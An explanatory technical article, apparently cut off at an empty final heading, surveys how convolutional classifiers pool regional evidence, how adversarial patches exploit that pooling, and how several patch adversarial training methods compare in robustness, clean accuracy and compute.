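# What patch-based adversarial training changes in how convolutional networks weigh image regions

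## How convolutional classifiers combine image regions and how patches exploit it

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to make a classifier mislabel the image. A person sees the patch at once and still recognizes the rest of the scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* with a photograph of a banana on a table. VGG16, a widely used classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a sticker printed with a patch on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view.

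One defence is patch adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on images containing patches and keep optimizing new patches against its current weights as it trains. How this changes the way the network weighs image regions is less clear. The network might use more of the scene, so that no single region can determine the output. Or it might learn to recognize patch-like regions and ignore them, while weighing everything else as before. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing how an ordinary classifier combines regions.

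### From a grid of features to one answer

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer applies one set of small filters at every position of its input, and the grid of positions gets coarser along the way. The final convolutional layer outputs the last feature map, where each cell holds a list of numbers describing what the filters have detected around that part of the image. In ResNet-50, the source of much of the evidence on patches, a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell.

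Global average pooling then averages the 49 lists into one. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step to replace the large fully connected layers of earlier networks. Averaging has no parameters to overfit, and it tolerates shifts of the object within the frame because it discards position. A linear head, a single layer of weights, turns the averaged list into one score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

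Let $h_i$ be the list in cell $i$, $N$ the number of cells, $\Theta$ the weights of the head and $b$ its constant terms. The logits $z$ of the image are then

$$z = \Theta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\Theta^\top h_i + b\big).$$

The second step holds because a linear function of an average equals the average of the linear function, and $b$ is the same in every cell. The bracket on the right is what the head would output for cell $i$ alone. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, call these values the local logits. The class scores of the whole image are therefore the mean of its local logits.

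Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used this rearrangement to draw heat maps in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, takes it further and treats the classifier as a multiple-instance learner, a model that learns from labels on whole bags of items without seeing a label for any single item. The image is the bag and the cells are the items.

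The equality depends on the head being linear. When Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with a three-layer nonlinear head, it classified whole images about as accurately as the linear version (71.4% against 70.5%), but only 16.3% of the cells on the object gave the right class, compared with 52.8% for the linear version.

### Class evidence in the individual cells

If the image's scores are the mean of its cells' scores, the image can be misclassified even when some cells give the right class. Karjauv checked this by applying the heads of trained classifiers to each cell separately on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, using bounding boxes to mark which cells overlap the object. ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of the images correctly, while at least one cell on the object gave the right class in 94.3% of the images. That second test is lenient because one cell is enough, and only 33.7%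 of all object cells were right. When Karjauv covered everything outside the object, 33.5% were still right, so these cells did not depend on the background.

ImageNet-A is a harder test, made up of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of them correctly, but the correct class ranked first in at least one of the 49 grid cells for 38.9%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes in every cell would achieve this for only about 5% of the photographs. A fairer comparison is with the network's top five predictions for the whole image, which included the correct class for 24.8% of the photographs, still fewer than the grid. In many of these failures, the network had recognized the object in some part of the image, but the other cells outweighed it in the average.

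Karjauv also built an artificial dataset in which each image contained three to five geometric symbols but was labeled with only one, picked at random. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on these images scored about 26%, which is what picking one of the visible symbols at random should score. Its individual cells predicted a symbol present in that cell 94% of the time. Whole-image labels are therefore enough to train the cells to identify the symbols they contain, at least for simple shapes.

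The cells also pick up context. When Karjauv covered the object, ResNet-50 still produced the right class in at least one background cell for 28.7% of the ImageNet images, compared with 34.5% when the object was visible. The rate rose for a few classes, such as the jacamar, a tropical bird, for which it went from 33.3% to 71.8%. Habitat may explain part of that, but the covering itself seems to matter too. After Karjauv used an image generator to remove a garden spider from one photograph, the cells on the web correctly gave "spider web". Laying the same mask over the empty web switched some of them to "garden spider".

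This example is only one image, but it is relevant to measuring how much a network relies on a region, meaning how much the prediction changes when that region is removed or altered. The network also responds to whatever replaces the region.

### How a few cells can outvote the rest

Averaging gives every cell the same weight, $1/N$, but doesn't limit how large a local logit can get. If the right class leads a wrong one by $d$ in the mean, a shift of $N \times d$ towards the wrong class in a single cell's logits is enough to cancel that lead. For ResNet-50, that shift is 49 times the lead. Ordinary photographs may never produce such a large value, but an attacker can search for one by optimizing pixels. If the patch influences $k$ cells, each needs to shift by only $N \times d / k$.

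Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches that covered 3% of the pixels on 5,000 ImageNet images. The attack made 99.9% of the image-level predictions wrong. Among the local predictions, 84.4% were wrong, but 59.9% had already been wrong on the clean images. The patch therefore corrupted roughly a quarter of the local predictions, which often would not have been enough to change the result of a simple majority vote. The size of the local logits explains the rest, since those for the attacker's class reached extremes far beyond those for the true class.

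Normal classification hardly depends on extreme local logits. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues clipped every local logit of ResNet-50 to between 0 and 15, and clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.5%. With a ceiling of 5, accuracy was still 99.0%. Several defences build on this by clipping or masking region scores. Metzen and Yatsura (2021) explain in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* that this stops a few very large scores from dominating the average. Their own network goes further and reduces each region's score for a class to 0 or 1.

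Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling encourages a network to detect all the distinctive parts of an object, because every low-scoring cell pulls the mean down. With max pooling, only the highest-scoring part matters. Their localization results are consistent with this. But encouraging a network to spread evidence across clean training images does not limit how much one cell can contribute in an attacked image.

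### Why a cell is more than its patch of pixels

The receptive field of a cell is the set of pixels that can affect it. In ResNet-50 it measures 483 × 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so a patch in one corner can in principle affect the local logits of all 49 cells, not just those of the cells it covers.

In practice, a patch's influence fades with distance. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence within a receptive field approaches a bell curve around the centre, so only a fraction of the field matters much. Xiang and colleagues also note that a patch far from a cell's centre has little effect on that cell. A patch therefore strongly alters the cells it covers, and alters surrounding cells less the farther away they are.

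Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that does little more than add up local evidence. Their BagNets resemble ResNet-50, but each cell depends on at most 33 × 33 pixels. The right class was still among the top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images, so small local features provide most of the information the task requires. They then tested how far standard networks also add up local evidence. They masked separate squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the single effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

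The pooling identity is therefore exact for feature-map cells but only approximate for regions of the image. A high local logit shows which cell contains evidence for the class, but the pixels responsible may be some distance from that cell's position in the image.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is the heat map that researchers most often use to show which regions support a class. Computing it takes four steps. The first is to take the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in the last feature map, which measures how much the score would rise if that number rose. The second is to average the gradient over all cells in each of the map's channels (2,048 in ResNet-50), which gives one weight per channel. The third is to multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels up cell by cell, and set negative sums to zero. The fourth is to enlarge the coarse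 grid to the size of the image. In a network with average pooling and a linear head, the channel weights are the head's own weights up to a constant factor, so the heat map shows the local logits of one class, without the constant term and without the cells that count against the class.

### The attack in exact terms

Most work on adversarial examples lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly, for instance by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch threat model, the statement of what the attacker may do, reverses this. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the attacked image as

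$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta,$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\delta$ holds the patch's pixels, which may take any valid value. The attacker thus chooses the content of the patch and, through $m$, its position. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) still works with essentially this model: any location, no bound on the change inside the region, and a region much smaller than the image. Authors differ on whether the patch may cover the object. Xiang and colleagues allow it, while Rao and colleagues keep the patch out of the image's centre so that it cannot simply hide what it is supposed to disguise.

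An image-specific patch needs to fool the network on only one picture, while a universal patch has to work on many, so Brown and colleagues optimized theirs for average success over random images, positions, sizes and rotations. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimized patches covering about 2% of an image for a single picture and position, and found that moving such a patch by one pixel brought back the original answer with high confidence. When they drew a new image and position at every optimization step, the resulting patches worked on unseen images and in most positions.

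A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, and an untargeted attack accepts any. The second is easier. With their single-image patches, Karmon and colleagues got the chosen class as the top answer in 91% of attempts and some wrong class in 98%. (These patches could take values outside the range of real pixels. Universal patches confined to valid values did worse, with 74.1% and 78.9%.)

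The patch's position also matters a good deal. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) slid ready-made universal patches over ImageNet images in steps of two pixels and recorded ResNet-50's prediction at each position. With patches of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, at least one position caused an error in 84% of images for one patch and 94% for another. The first patch succeeded only 39% of the time at a random position. The worst-case figures probably overstate the patches' effect somewhat, since a plain grey square tried in thousands of places would also cause errors on some borderline images. Still, the gap explains why some attacks add location optimization, which searches for the position that raises the network's loss most, to their search for the patch's pixels.

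Researchers disagree about why such a small region can determine the classification. Brown and colleagues suggest that, because training images may contain several objects but carry one label, networks learn to detect the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by computing which pixel changes would restore the original class. Many of the changes fell outside the patch, and in some images hardly any fell inside it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the patch absorbs all the network's attention. It is easier to explain if the class score is a mean over cells, because strengthening the original class in any cell then raises its score, so useful changes exist all over the image.

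### Adversarial training as a contest

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, as two nested optimization problems. The inner problem is the attack: for a given image, find the permitted alteration that makes the network's loss, its penalty for a wrong answer, as large as possible. The outer problem is training: find the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. In symbols,

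$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label of image $x$, $L$ for the loss and $A(x)$ for the set of altered images that the threat model permits. If $A(x)$ contains every image that differs slightly from $x$ in any or all pixels, this is small-perturbation adversarial training. If it contains every image that a patch can produce from $x$, it is patch adversarial training.

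Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training usually relies on projected gradient ascent, which changes the pixels in small steps that increase the loss and returns them to the permitted range after each step. Mądry and colleagues had reason to think this was good enough for small perturbations. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. That result does not necessarily carry over to patches, which change few pixels by large amounts and require the search to choose a position as well. If the search is weak, the network is trained only on weak patches.

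Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and robust error is 100% minus that. In Xiang and colleagues' evaluation on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 not trained against patches has a clean accuracy of 76.1% and a robust accuracy of about 0.1% under their 3% patch. A longer search for patches can only uncover more failures, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible patch. Careful evaluations therefore add restarts, which rerun the attack from new random starting points, and use adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs and optimizes against the defended network.

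## How classifiers are trained against optimized patches

### The gap that small-perturbation training leaves

In 2019, small-perturbation adversarial training was the most dependable defence against attacks that change every pixel slightly. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether it also protects against attacks that someone could carry out with printed objects. They chose two known attacks, one using eyeglass frames printed with an optimized pattern that makes a face classifier misidentify the wearer, and the other using optimized stickers on a stop sign. They simulated both attacks digitally, letting the optimizer change only the pixels of the frames or the stickers.

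The face classifier distinguished ten people and was right on 98.9% of clean test images. The frames covered 6.5% of the pixels. Wu and colleagues retrained the network on small perturbations, letting each pixel change by at most 4 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 16, training made no progress. The network trained with a limit of 8 resisted the attack best, but it recognized fewer than 70% of the faces without any attack and fewer than 40% when the attack on the frames was strong enough. Raising the limit in stages, up to 32, preserved more clean accuracy but gave less protection. On 40 stop signs, the best version was right 42.5% of the time after 1,000 attack steps, compared with 25% for a network with no adversarial training.

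Small perturbations might be too hard to train against, or they might prepare the network for the wrong attack. Wu and colleagues found support for the second explanation when they attacked the same networks with the kind of perturbation used in training. A face network trained in stages up to a perturbation limit of 16 still classified 73.6% of images correctly when every pixel could change by up to 8, compared with 0% for the original network. The training had worked against small perturbations, but none of the training images contained a region whose pixels had changed completely.

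Small-perturbation training can give some protection against patches. On traffic signs, the network trained in stages beat the undefended one against universal patches of every size Wu and colleagues tried, including by 51.1% to 33.1% when the patch covered a fifth of the image. On faces, the trained network did much worse than the undefended one when patches covered 5% of the image (48.3% against 80.7%), and did better only with larger patches. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also reports some benefit against patches for object detectors, networks that locate and label every object in a scene. Training on the patches themselves is a more direct remedy, and the main designs differ in how they find a patch worth training on.

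### A fresh patch for every image

Rao and colleagues train on image-specific patches, which are relatively cheap to compute. The attack starts with a square of random pixel values and repeatedly applies the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta + \epsilon\, m \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L\big)\Big).$$

As before, $\delta$ holds the patch's pixels and the mask $m$ marks its position. The attack is untargeted, so it changes each pixel value in the direction that raises the network's loss on the correct label. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives this direction. Because the attack uses only the sign, every value moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, regardless of the gradient's size. The mask confines the change to the patch, and clipping keeps the values within the valid range.

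After each pixel update, the attack tests whether moving the patch would raise the loss. It shifts the patch two pixels in one or more directions, keeping its content unchanged, and runs the network again for each shift. If any shift raises the loss, the patch moves in the direction that raises it most. Otherwise it stays where it is. The attack returns the version of the patch with the highest loss, which may not be the last one.

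This is a greedy search. A patch can get stuck where every small move weakens the attack, even if a position across the image would be much worse for the network. Rao and colleagues trained a separate network under each of four placement rules:

- **Fixed position:** the patch always sits three pixels from the top and left edges.
- **Random position:** the patch gets a random position for each image and stays there.
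- **Random-direction search:** the patch starts at a random position, and each step tests one direction drawn at random.
- **Full search:** the patch starts at a random position, and each step tests all four directions.

The images were 32 × 32 pixels and came from CIFAR10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Each patch measured 8 × 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and the attack ran for 25 steps from a single start. At two pixels per step, a patch could travel up to 50 pixels, more than the width of the image, so the greedy search limited the attack more than the number of steps did.

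Half the images in each training batch carry a patch and half are clean. The network's weights $w$ therefore minimize a sum of two averages,

$$\min_{w}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{m,\delta} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta;\,w),\,y\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),\,y)\big]\Big\},$$

where $f$ is the classifier. The clean half is there to preserve accuracy on ordinary images, and in these experiments it was preserved.

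Rao and colleagues keep patches out of the central 10 × 10 pixels, where they assume the object's essential features lie. When they lifted this restriction, accuracy dropped significantly, even with patches of random noise. Because patches never cover the centre during training, the network could in principle reduce its loss just by giving the border less weight.

As a control, Rao and colleagues trained a network on patches with random content at random positions. It became robust to clutter but not to optimized patches, and it misclassified 99.9% of the CIFAR10 test images under their strongest attack. Training on optimized patches lowered this error rate to 63.3% when the patches were placed at random and to 45.1% when a full search chose their positions. Optimized content is therefore essential, and on CIFAR10 a position search reduces errors considerably further. On the traffic signs,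 testing one random direction at each step of the search worked as well as testing all four.

### Choosing the position before the content

Wu and colleagues search for the patch's position and its pattern separately. In their method, Defense against Occlusion Attacks, they assume that the attacker can place a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image, including over the object, and fill it with any pattern. Finding the worst case by brute force would require optimizing a pattern at every possible position, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

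The method starts with a plain grey rectangle. It slides the rectangle over the image, runs the network at each position and records where the loss is highest. It then fixes the rectangle there and optimizes its pixels by projected gradient ascent, typically for 30 or 50 steps. In the procedure of Rao and colleagues, by contrast, the patch can move after every change to its pixels.

Even the grey search is slow. On a face image of 224 × 224 pixels, moving in steps of five pixels still leaves up to 44 × 44 positions, and each one requires a pass through the network. A shortcut uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the unaltered image, which takes only one pass forward and one back. Every candidate rectangle $R$ gets the score

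$$s(R) = \sum_{i \in R} (\nabla L_i)^2,$$

where $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. A high score marks a region where small changes would affect the loss strongly. The method keeps the positions with the highest scores, 30 for faces and 10 for traffic signs, and tries the grey rectangle only there.

Both searches only approximate the damage that an optimized pattern could do in a region. The exhaustive search measures how much worse the network does when a grey rectangle hides the region, and the gradient search measures how sensitive the network is to tiny changes there. Training with the gradient search gave slightly less protection on the stop signs, with 84% classified correctly after 1,000 attack steps, compared with 90.5% for the exhaustive search. That gap could be partly chance, since the test set had only 40 signs.

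The grey search has a side effect on how the network weighs regions. A grey rectangle contains no evidence for a wrong class, so it does the most harm where it hides something the network depends on. In Wu and colleagues' face examples, the rectangles landed on the eyes and the upper lip, and they note that the faces also became harder for people to recognize. Because training repeatedly hides the evidence the network relies on most, the network can lower its loss only by using evidence from other regions. The protected centre in the other procedure removes much of the pressure to do so.

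The rectangles measured 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels for faces, about 10% of the image, and 10 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels for 32 × 32 traffic signs, about 5%. Their shape made little difference on faces as long as the search for their contents ran long enough, but squares worked significantly better on signs. Training used the standard objective of Mądry and colleagues, with no separate term for clean images, and took only five epochs, or passes through the data.

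### A store of universal patches

Universal patches are harder to train against. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,F(x,\xi,r),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\xi$ is the patch, $r$ its random placement and $F$ the operation that pastes it into the image. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues the maximum stands inside the average, so the attack solves a separate small problem for each image. Here the maximum stands outside, and one patch must maximize the average loss over all images and placements. Judging a single candidate properly takes many images. The answer then goes out of date with the next training step, because the step changes the weights that the patch exploits.

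Some earlier methods computed a set of universal perturbations in advance or updated it only occasionally, which lets the network overfit to that set. Another earlier method, universal adversarial training, keeps one patch and improves it by a single gradient step per batch. This takes little computation, but the network trains against only one patch at a time.

Meta adversarial training stores 1,000 patches and improves them alongside the network. Each stored patch has its own target class and step size, which never change. For every training image, the procedure runs as follows:

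1. Draw five stored patches at random, paste each at a random position, and pick the one that gives the highest loss.
2. Refine a copy of it on this image with five signed-gradient steps towards its target class.
3. Update the network's weights on the image with the refined patch.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the refined one.

The last step is the update rule

$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi,\qquad \sigma = 0.25,$$

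in which $\Xi$ is the stored patch and $\xi$ the refined copy. Metzen and colleagues take this rule from REPTILE, a meta-learning algorithm, meaning one that learns good starting points for later optimization. If several images in a batch use the same stored patch, it moves towards the average of their refined copies.

All five refinement steps use the same image and the same placement, so the refined patch fits that one case too closely. The small value of $\sigma$ compensates for this by letting the stored patch adopt only a quarter of the change. Over many images, changes that suit only one image should largely cancel out, while changes that help the attack on most images add up. With $\sigma = 1$, a single refinement step and a single stored patch, the procedure becomes universal adversarial training.

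Each of the thousand patches has a fixed target class and step size, which keeps the patches from all converging on the same weakness. The targets rotate through the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the dataset used in the experiments, so that each class gets five patches. The step sizes are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Large steps let a patch explore widely, while small steps make finer adjustments.

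Each stored patch begins as a shrunken training image of its target class, which turned out to be the most important choice. Under the strongest universal patches that Metzen and colleagues could find, the full method kept 53% accuracy, compared with 23% when the stored patches began as random noise. Removing any one of the other main parts of the method left accuracy between 45% and 50%. A baseline that stored no patches and ran five steps from new random noise for every image kept 6%. Five steps are evidently too few to build a strong patch from noise, though they are enough to update one that is already strong.

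Starting patches from real images also changes what the network has to learn. Early in training, a patch is in effect a small photograph of another object pasted over part of the scene. If a photograph of a chimpanzee has a small picture of an orange pasted on it, the correct label is still "chimpanzee". The network must learn to give the small picture less weight, even though it shows a real object that the network would otherwise be right to recognize.

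The patches measured 24 × 24 pixels on 64 × 64 images, or about 14% of the area, more than twice the share Rao and colleagues used. Their positions varied at random by up to 26 pixels from the image's centre, so they often covered the object. The procedure searched for harmful positions only by choosing among five random draws. Every training image carried a patch, but accuracy on clean images did not fall.

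### A generator that makes the patches

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, had instead trained a second network to produce universal patches faster. Existing attacks took several minutes to optimize one patch, while a trained generator produces one in a single forward pass, which takes less than a second.

The generator turns a list of random numbers and a target class into a 64 × 64 pixel image. Different random numbers give different patches for the same class. The system cuts the image to a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the picture and pastes it in. As with the stored patches of Metzen and colleagues, the position is random rather than found by a search, and the patch may land on the object.

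The arrangement borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Here the classifier takes the place of the second network. The generator's loss is

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[J\big(f(A(G(z,c),x,l,t)),\,c\big)\big].$$

$G(z,c)$ is the patch generated from random numbers $z$ for target class $c$, and $A$ pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$ with rotation and scaling $t$. $J$ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is small when the classifier $f$ gives the stated class a high probability. The generator's loss is therefore lower when its patches make the classifier predict $c$.

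The classifier minimizes

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\big[J(f(\hat{x}),\,y) + J(f(x),\,y) + \lambda\,J(f(w),\,c)\big],\qquad \lambda = 2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the image with its patch, $y$ is the image's true class and $w$ is a real photograph of the target class. $J(f(\hat{x}),y)$ penalizes errors on patched images, and $J(f(x),y)$ penalizes errors on clean ones. The term with $w$ closes a loophole. If the generator keeps making patches that imitate toasters, the classifier could defend itself by hardly ever answering "toaster". Real photographs of toasters in the training data make that costly, and Gittings and colleagues gave this term double weight.

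The generator's patches look like abstract versions of the target object in striking colours. To keep all parts of its loss low, the classifier has to respond to a real object of the class without responding to an imitation of it. It could do this by learning what distinguishes the imitation, and so recognizing patches and discounting them. It could also do well by requiring evidence from more of the image before predicting "toaster".

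Gittings and colleagues started with VGG-19, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 networks already trained on ImageNet. For the first 500 epochs they trained only the generator, whose patches came to fool the unchanged VGG-19 about 80% of the time. Then they alternated between training the generator and training the classifier with every batch. The classifier's learning rate was 0.0000002, one five-thousandth of the generator's, so its weights moved very slowly from their pretrained values. Most experiments used ten target classes, but training with anywhere from 1 to 50 made little difference to how many patched images the networks classified correctly.

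A generator and a store of patches have a similar aim but represent the attacker differently. A stored patch can keep exposing the classifier to a weakness that other patches no longer exploit. A generator uses one set of weights for all its patches, so an update that improves one can change the rest. But it can produce unlimited new patches, which leaves the classifier no fixed list to memorize. None of these works compares the two directly in an experiment.

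### Training against positions alone

In all the designs so far, the attacker optimizes the patch's pixels. Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, instead fix the pixels and optimize only the patch's position and rotation. Their patch, typically a cartoon sticker on a face, is therefore not strictly an adversarial patch, but it isolates the contribution of position.

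Wei and colleagues first pasted a fixed pattern at every point of a grid on 100 face images and recorded where it caused an error. The harmful positions formed clusters, and for a given face the clusters largely overlapped between different face classifiers. A search that returns only the worst position misses most of these positions, so they describe harmful positions by a probability distribution made up of five bell curves over horizontal position, vertical position and rotation. A separate mapping network takes the face image as input and outputs the centre and width of each curve.

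To train the mapping network, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\vartheta)}\big[L(\vartheta) - \lambda \log p(\vartheta)\big],\qquad \lambda = 0.1,$$

where $\vartheta$ stands for a position and rotation, $p(\vartheta)$ for its probability density and $L(\vartheta)$ for the classifier's loss with the sticker placed there. The part with the logarithm is an entropy bonus, which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without it, the distribution could shrink to a single point. The five curves always have equal weight, because in practice the distribution tended to collapse to one of them when the weights could change. In each round of training, the mapping network first takes a step towards more harmful positions. The procedure then samples positions from the distribution and trains the classifier on the resulting images together with clean ones.

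Wei and colleagues tested the method with four attacks that search for sticker positions. Against FaceNet, a face-recognition network, with ordinary training, the attacks succeeded on between 42.2% and 84.3% of the images. Training with stickers at random positions reduced this to between 19.9% and 59.4%. Training on the learned distributions reduced it to between 1.6% and 6.0%. The number of curves mattered for one of the attacks, RHDE, which succeeded 12.9% of the time after training with a single curve and 4.5% after training with five. (The text of the paper gives 5.6% for the latter.)

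The closest competitor to training on distributions was training on patches whose pattern and position both changed. Three of the four attacks succeeded less often against the FaceNet trained on distributions than against the one trained this way, but the fourth succeeded slightly more often (1.6% against 0.8%). The results were closer on a second network, ArcFace, where random placement was enough to hold two of the four attacks to about 2%. Learning the distribution clearly helps, but how much depends on the network. In these tests the sticker also never covers the facial features, much as Rao and colleagues keep patches out of the centre, so the results do not show what happens when it hides the eyes or mouth.

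### What detectors add

More recent patch training has turned to object detectors, where a single image may contain many objects and each could carry a patch. Li and colleagues argue that the position searches of 2019 and 2020 would take too much computation for detectors, because they need extra passes through the network for every candidate position. Their method places a patch at random within each object's bounding box, divides it into smaller squares, and keeps the half with the largest gradients, which takes no extra passes. This resembles the gradient shortlist of Wu and colleagues, but omits the later check with a grey rectangle.

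Random placement is also meant to keep the network from using the patch as a clue to the right answer. Li and colleagues warn that if the patch always sat at the same place relative to the box, the detector could use it to work out where the box is. Classifiers don't predict boxes, but any network can exploit whatever is constant about its training patches.

Li and colleagues also bring back small perturbations, adding to the patches a change of up to 4, on the scale from 0 to 255, in every pixel of the image. This affects every region without hiding any of them. They had first tried larger patches, hoping to protect detectors against patterned clothing that covers most of a person, but doubling the patch size made the detector much less robust. They suspect that the network lacked the capacity to learn from such images, or that the patches destroyed too much of the object.

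Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) argue in *IPG* that separate optimizations tend to produce similar patches, so a network trained on them may be robust only to the positions and shapes it has seen. Their attack optimizes a patch on a random subset of the images, saves the result, and continues from there with a new subset. In 113 hours it produced 25 patches against a YOLOv5 detector, while the usual method took 49 hours to produce one. The patches were somewhat weaker on average, hiding 60% of objects compared with 67%. For training, the added variety could outweigh the loss in strength, and the same reasoning underlies the thousand patches stored by Metzen and colleagues.

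### The five classifier designs side by side

The table lists the training settings that most affect what a network can learn about patches: what the patches contain, where they appear, whether they may hide the object, and whether clean images have their own term in the loss.

| Design | Patch content in training | Position in training | May cover the object's main features | Share of image | Separate clean images |
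|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Optimized for each image, any wrong class | Fixed, random, or moved step by step | No, centre protected | 6.25% | Yes, half of each batch |
| Wu and colleagues | Optimized for each image, any wrong class | Worst position for a grey rectangle | Yes | About 5% or 10% | No |
| Metzen and colleagues | 1,000 stored patches, refined towards set classes | Random, best of five draws | Yes | About 14% | No |
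| Gittings and colleagues | Made by a generator for a set class | Random, with rotation and scaling | Yes | 1% to 25% | Yes, plus real images of the target class |
| Wei and colleagues | Fixed sticker | Sampled from a learned distribution | No, facial features protected | Small sticker | Yes |

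## What the training costs in compute and clean accuracy

### Counting passes through the network

Ordinary training takes one forward pass and one backward pass per image. Patch adversarial training also has to build the patch, and each step of the attack that builds it takes another forward and backward pass.

Rao and colleagues train on batches of 100 images, attack half of them and run the attack for 25 steps. If one image's forward pass counts as one unit of compute and its backward pass as two, a common rule of thumb, ordinary training takes 100 × 3 = 300 units per batch. Optimizing patches at random positions adds 50 × 25 × 3 = 3,750 units, for a total of 4,050. The random-direction search needs one extra forward pass per step to test a shift, which raises the total to 5,300. The full search needs four extra forward passes per step, for a total of 9,050 units, about 30 times as much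 compute as ordinary training.

This search takes fairly little compute because it tests only neighbouring positions. The exhaustive grey-rectangle search of Wu and colleagues can take 1,936 units of compute for one face image, compared with 150 for 50 steps of pixel optimization. Using gradients to shortlist positions cuts the search to 33 units. The exhaustive version was still practical with about 3,200 training faces and five epochs.

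Neither kind of search scales easily to ImageNet. At the two-pixel spacing that Kimhi and colleagues used, each image has 12,544 patch positions. Trying all of them on each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take about 15 billion forward passes per epoch. The greedy search of Rao and colleagues needs the same number of passes at any image size, but in 25 steps it can move a patch less than a quarter of the way across a 224-pixel image.

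### Better content or better positions

With limited compute, engineers have to choose between optimizing a patch's pixels for longer and searching for a better position. Rao and colleagues compared the two by allowing every attack 50 forward passes per image during training. This was enough for 50 steps without a position search, 25 with the random-direction search, and 10 with the full search. They then tested all the networks against the same strong attack, which used the full search.

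| Patch position in training | Attack steps | Units per patched image | Robust error, CIFAR10 | Robust error, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50 | 150 | 76.9% | 91.6% |
| Random | 50 | 150 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| Random-direction search | 25 | 100 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Full search | 10 | 70 | 56.5% | 23.2% |

The budgets are equal only in forward passes. Each step also takes a backward pass, and random placement took more steps, so it used more than twice as much compute as the full search (third column). The extra compute does not explain random placement's lead on CIFAR10. With 25 steps, the full search used 175 units per patched image and the robust error was 45.1%, compared with 35.7% for random placement with 150 units. Random placement with 25 steps had a robust error of 63.3%, so doubling its steps reduced this network's error more than adding a position search did.

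Doubling the steps did not help random placement on the traffic signs, where robust error rose from 16.4% to 20.0%. The random-direction search roughly halved that error with two thirds of the compute. The full search did poorly with 10 steps but reached 10.6% robust error with 25, so a good position does not make up for pixels that the attack has barely optimized.

The datasets probably differ because patch position matters more on the signs. A patch in a fixed corner makes an ordinarily trained CIFAR10 network misclassify 99.9% of images. On the signs, a patch in the same corner causes 12.5% errors, compared with 98.8% when the attack can search for a position. Random placement will often miss the harmful positions if there are only some, but if nearly every position is harmful, the network needs training on stronger patches. But Rao and colleagues trained one network per setting, so the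 smaller differences in the table could be chance.

### Measured training times

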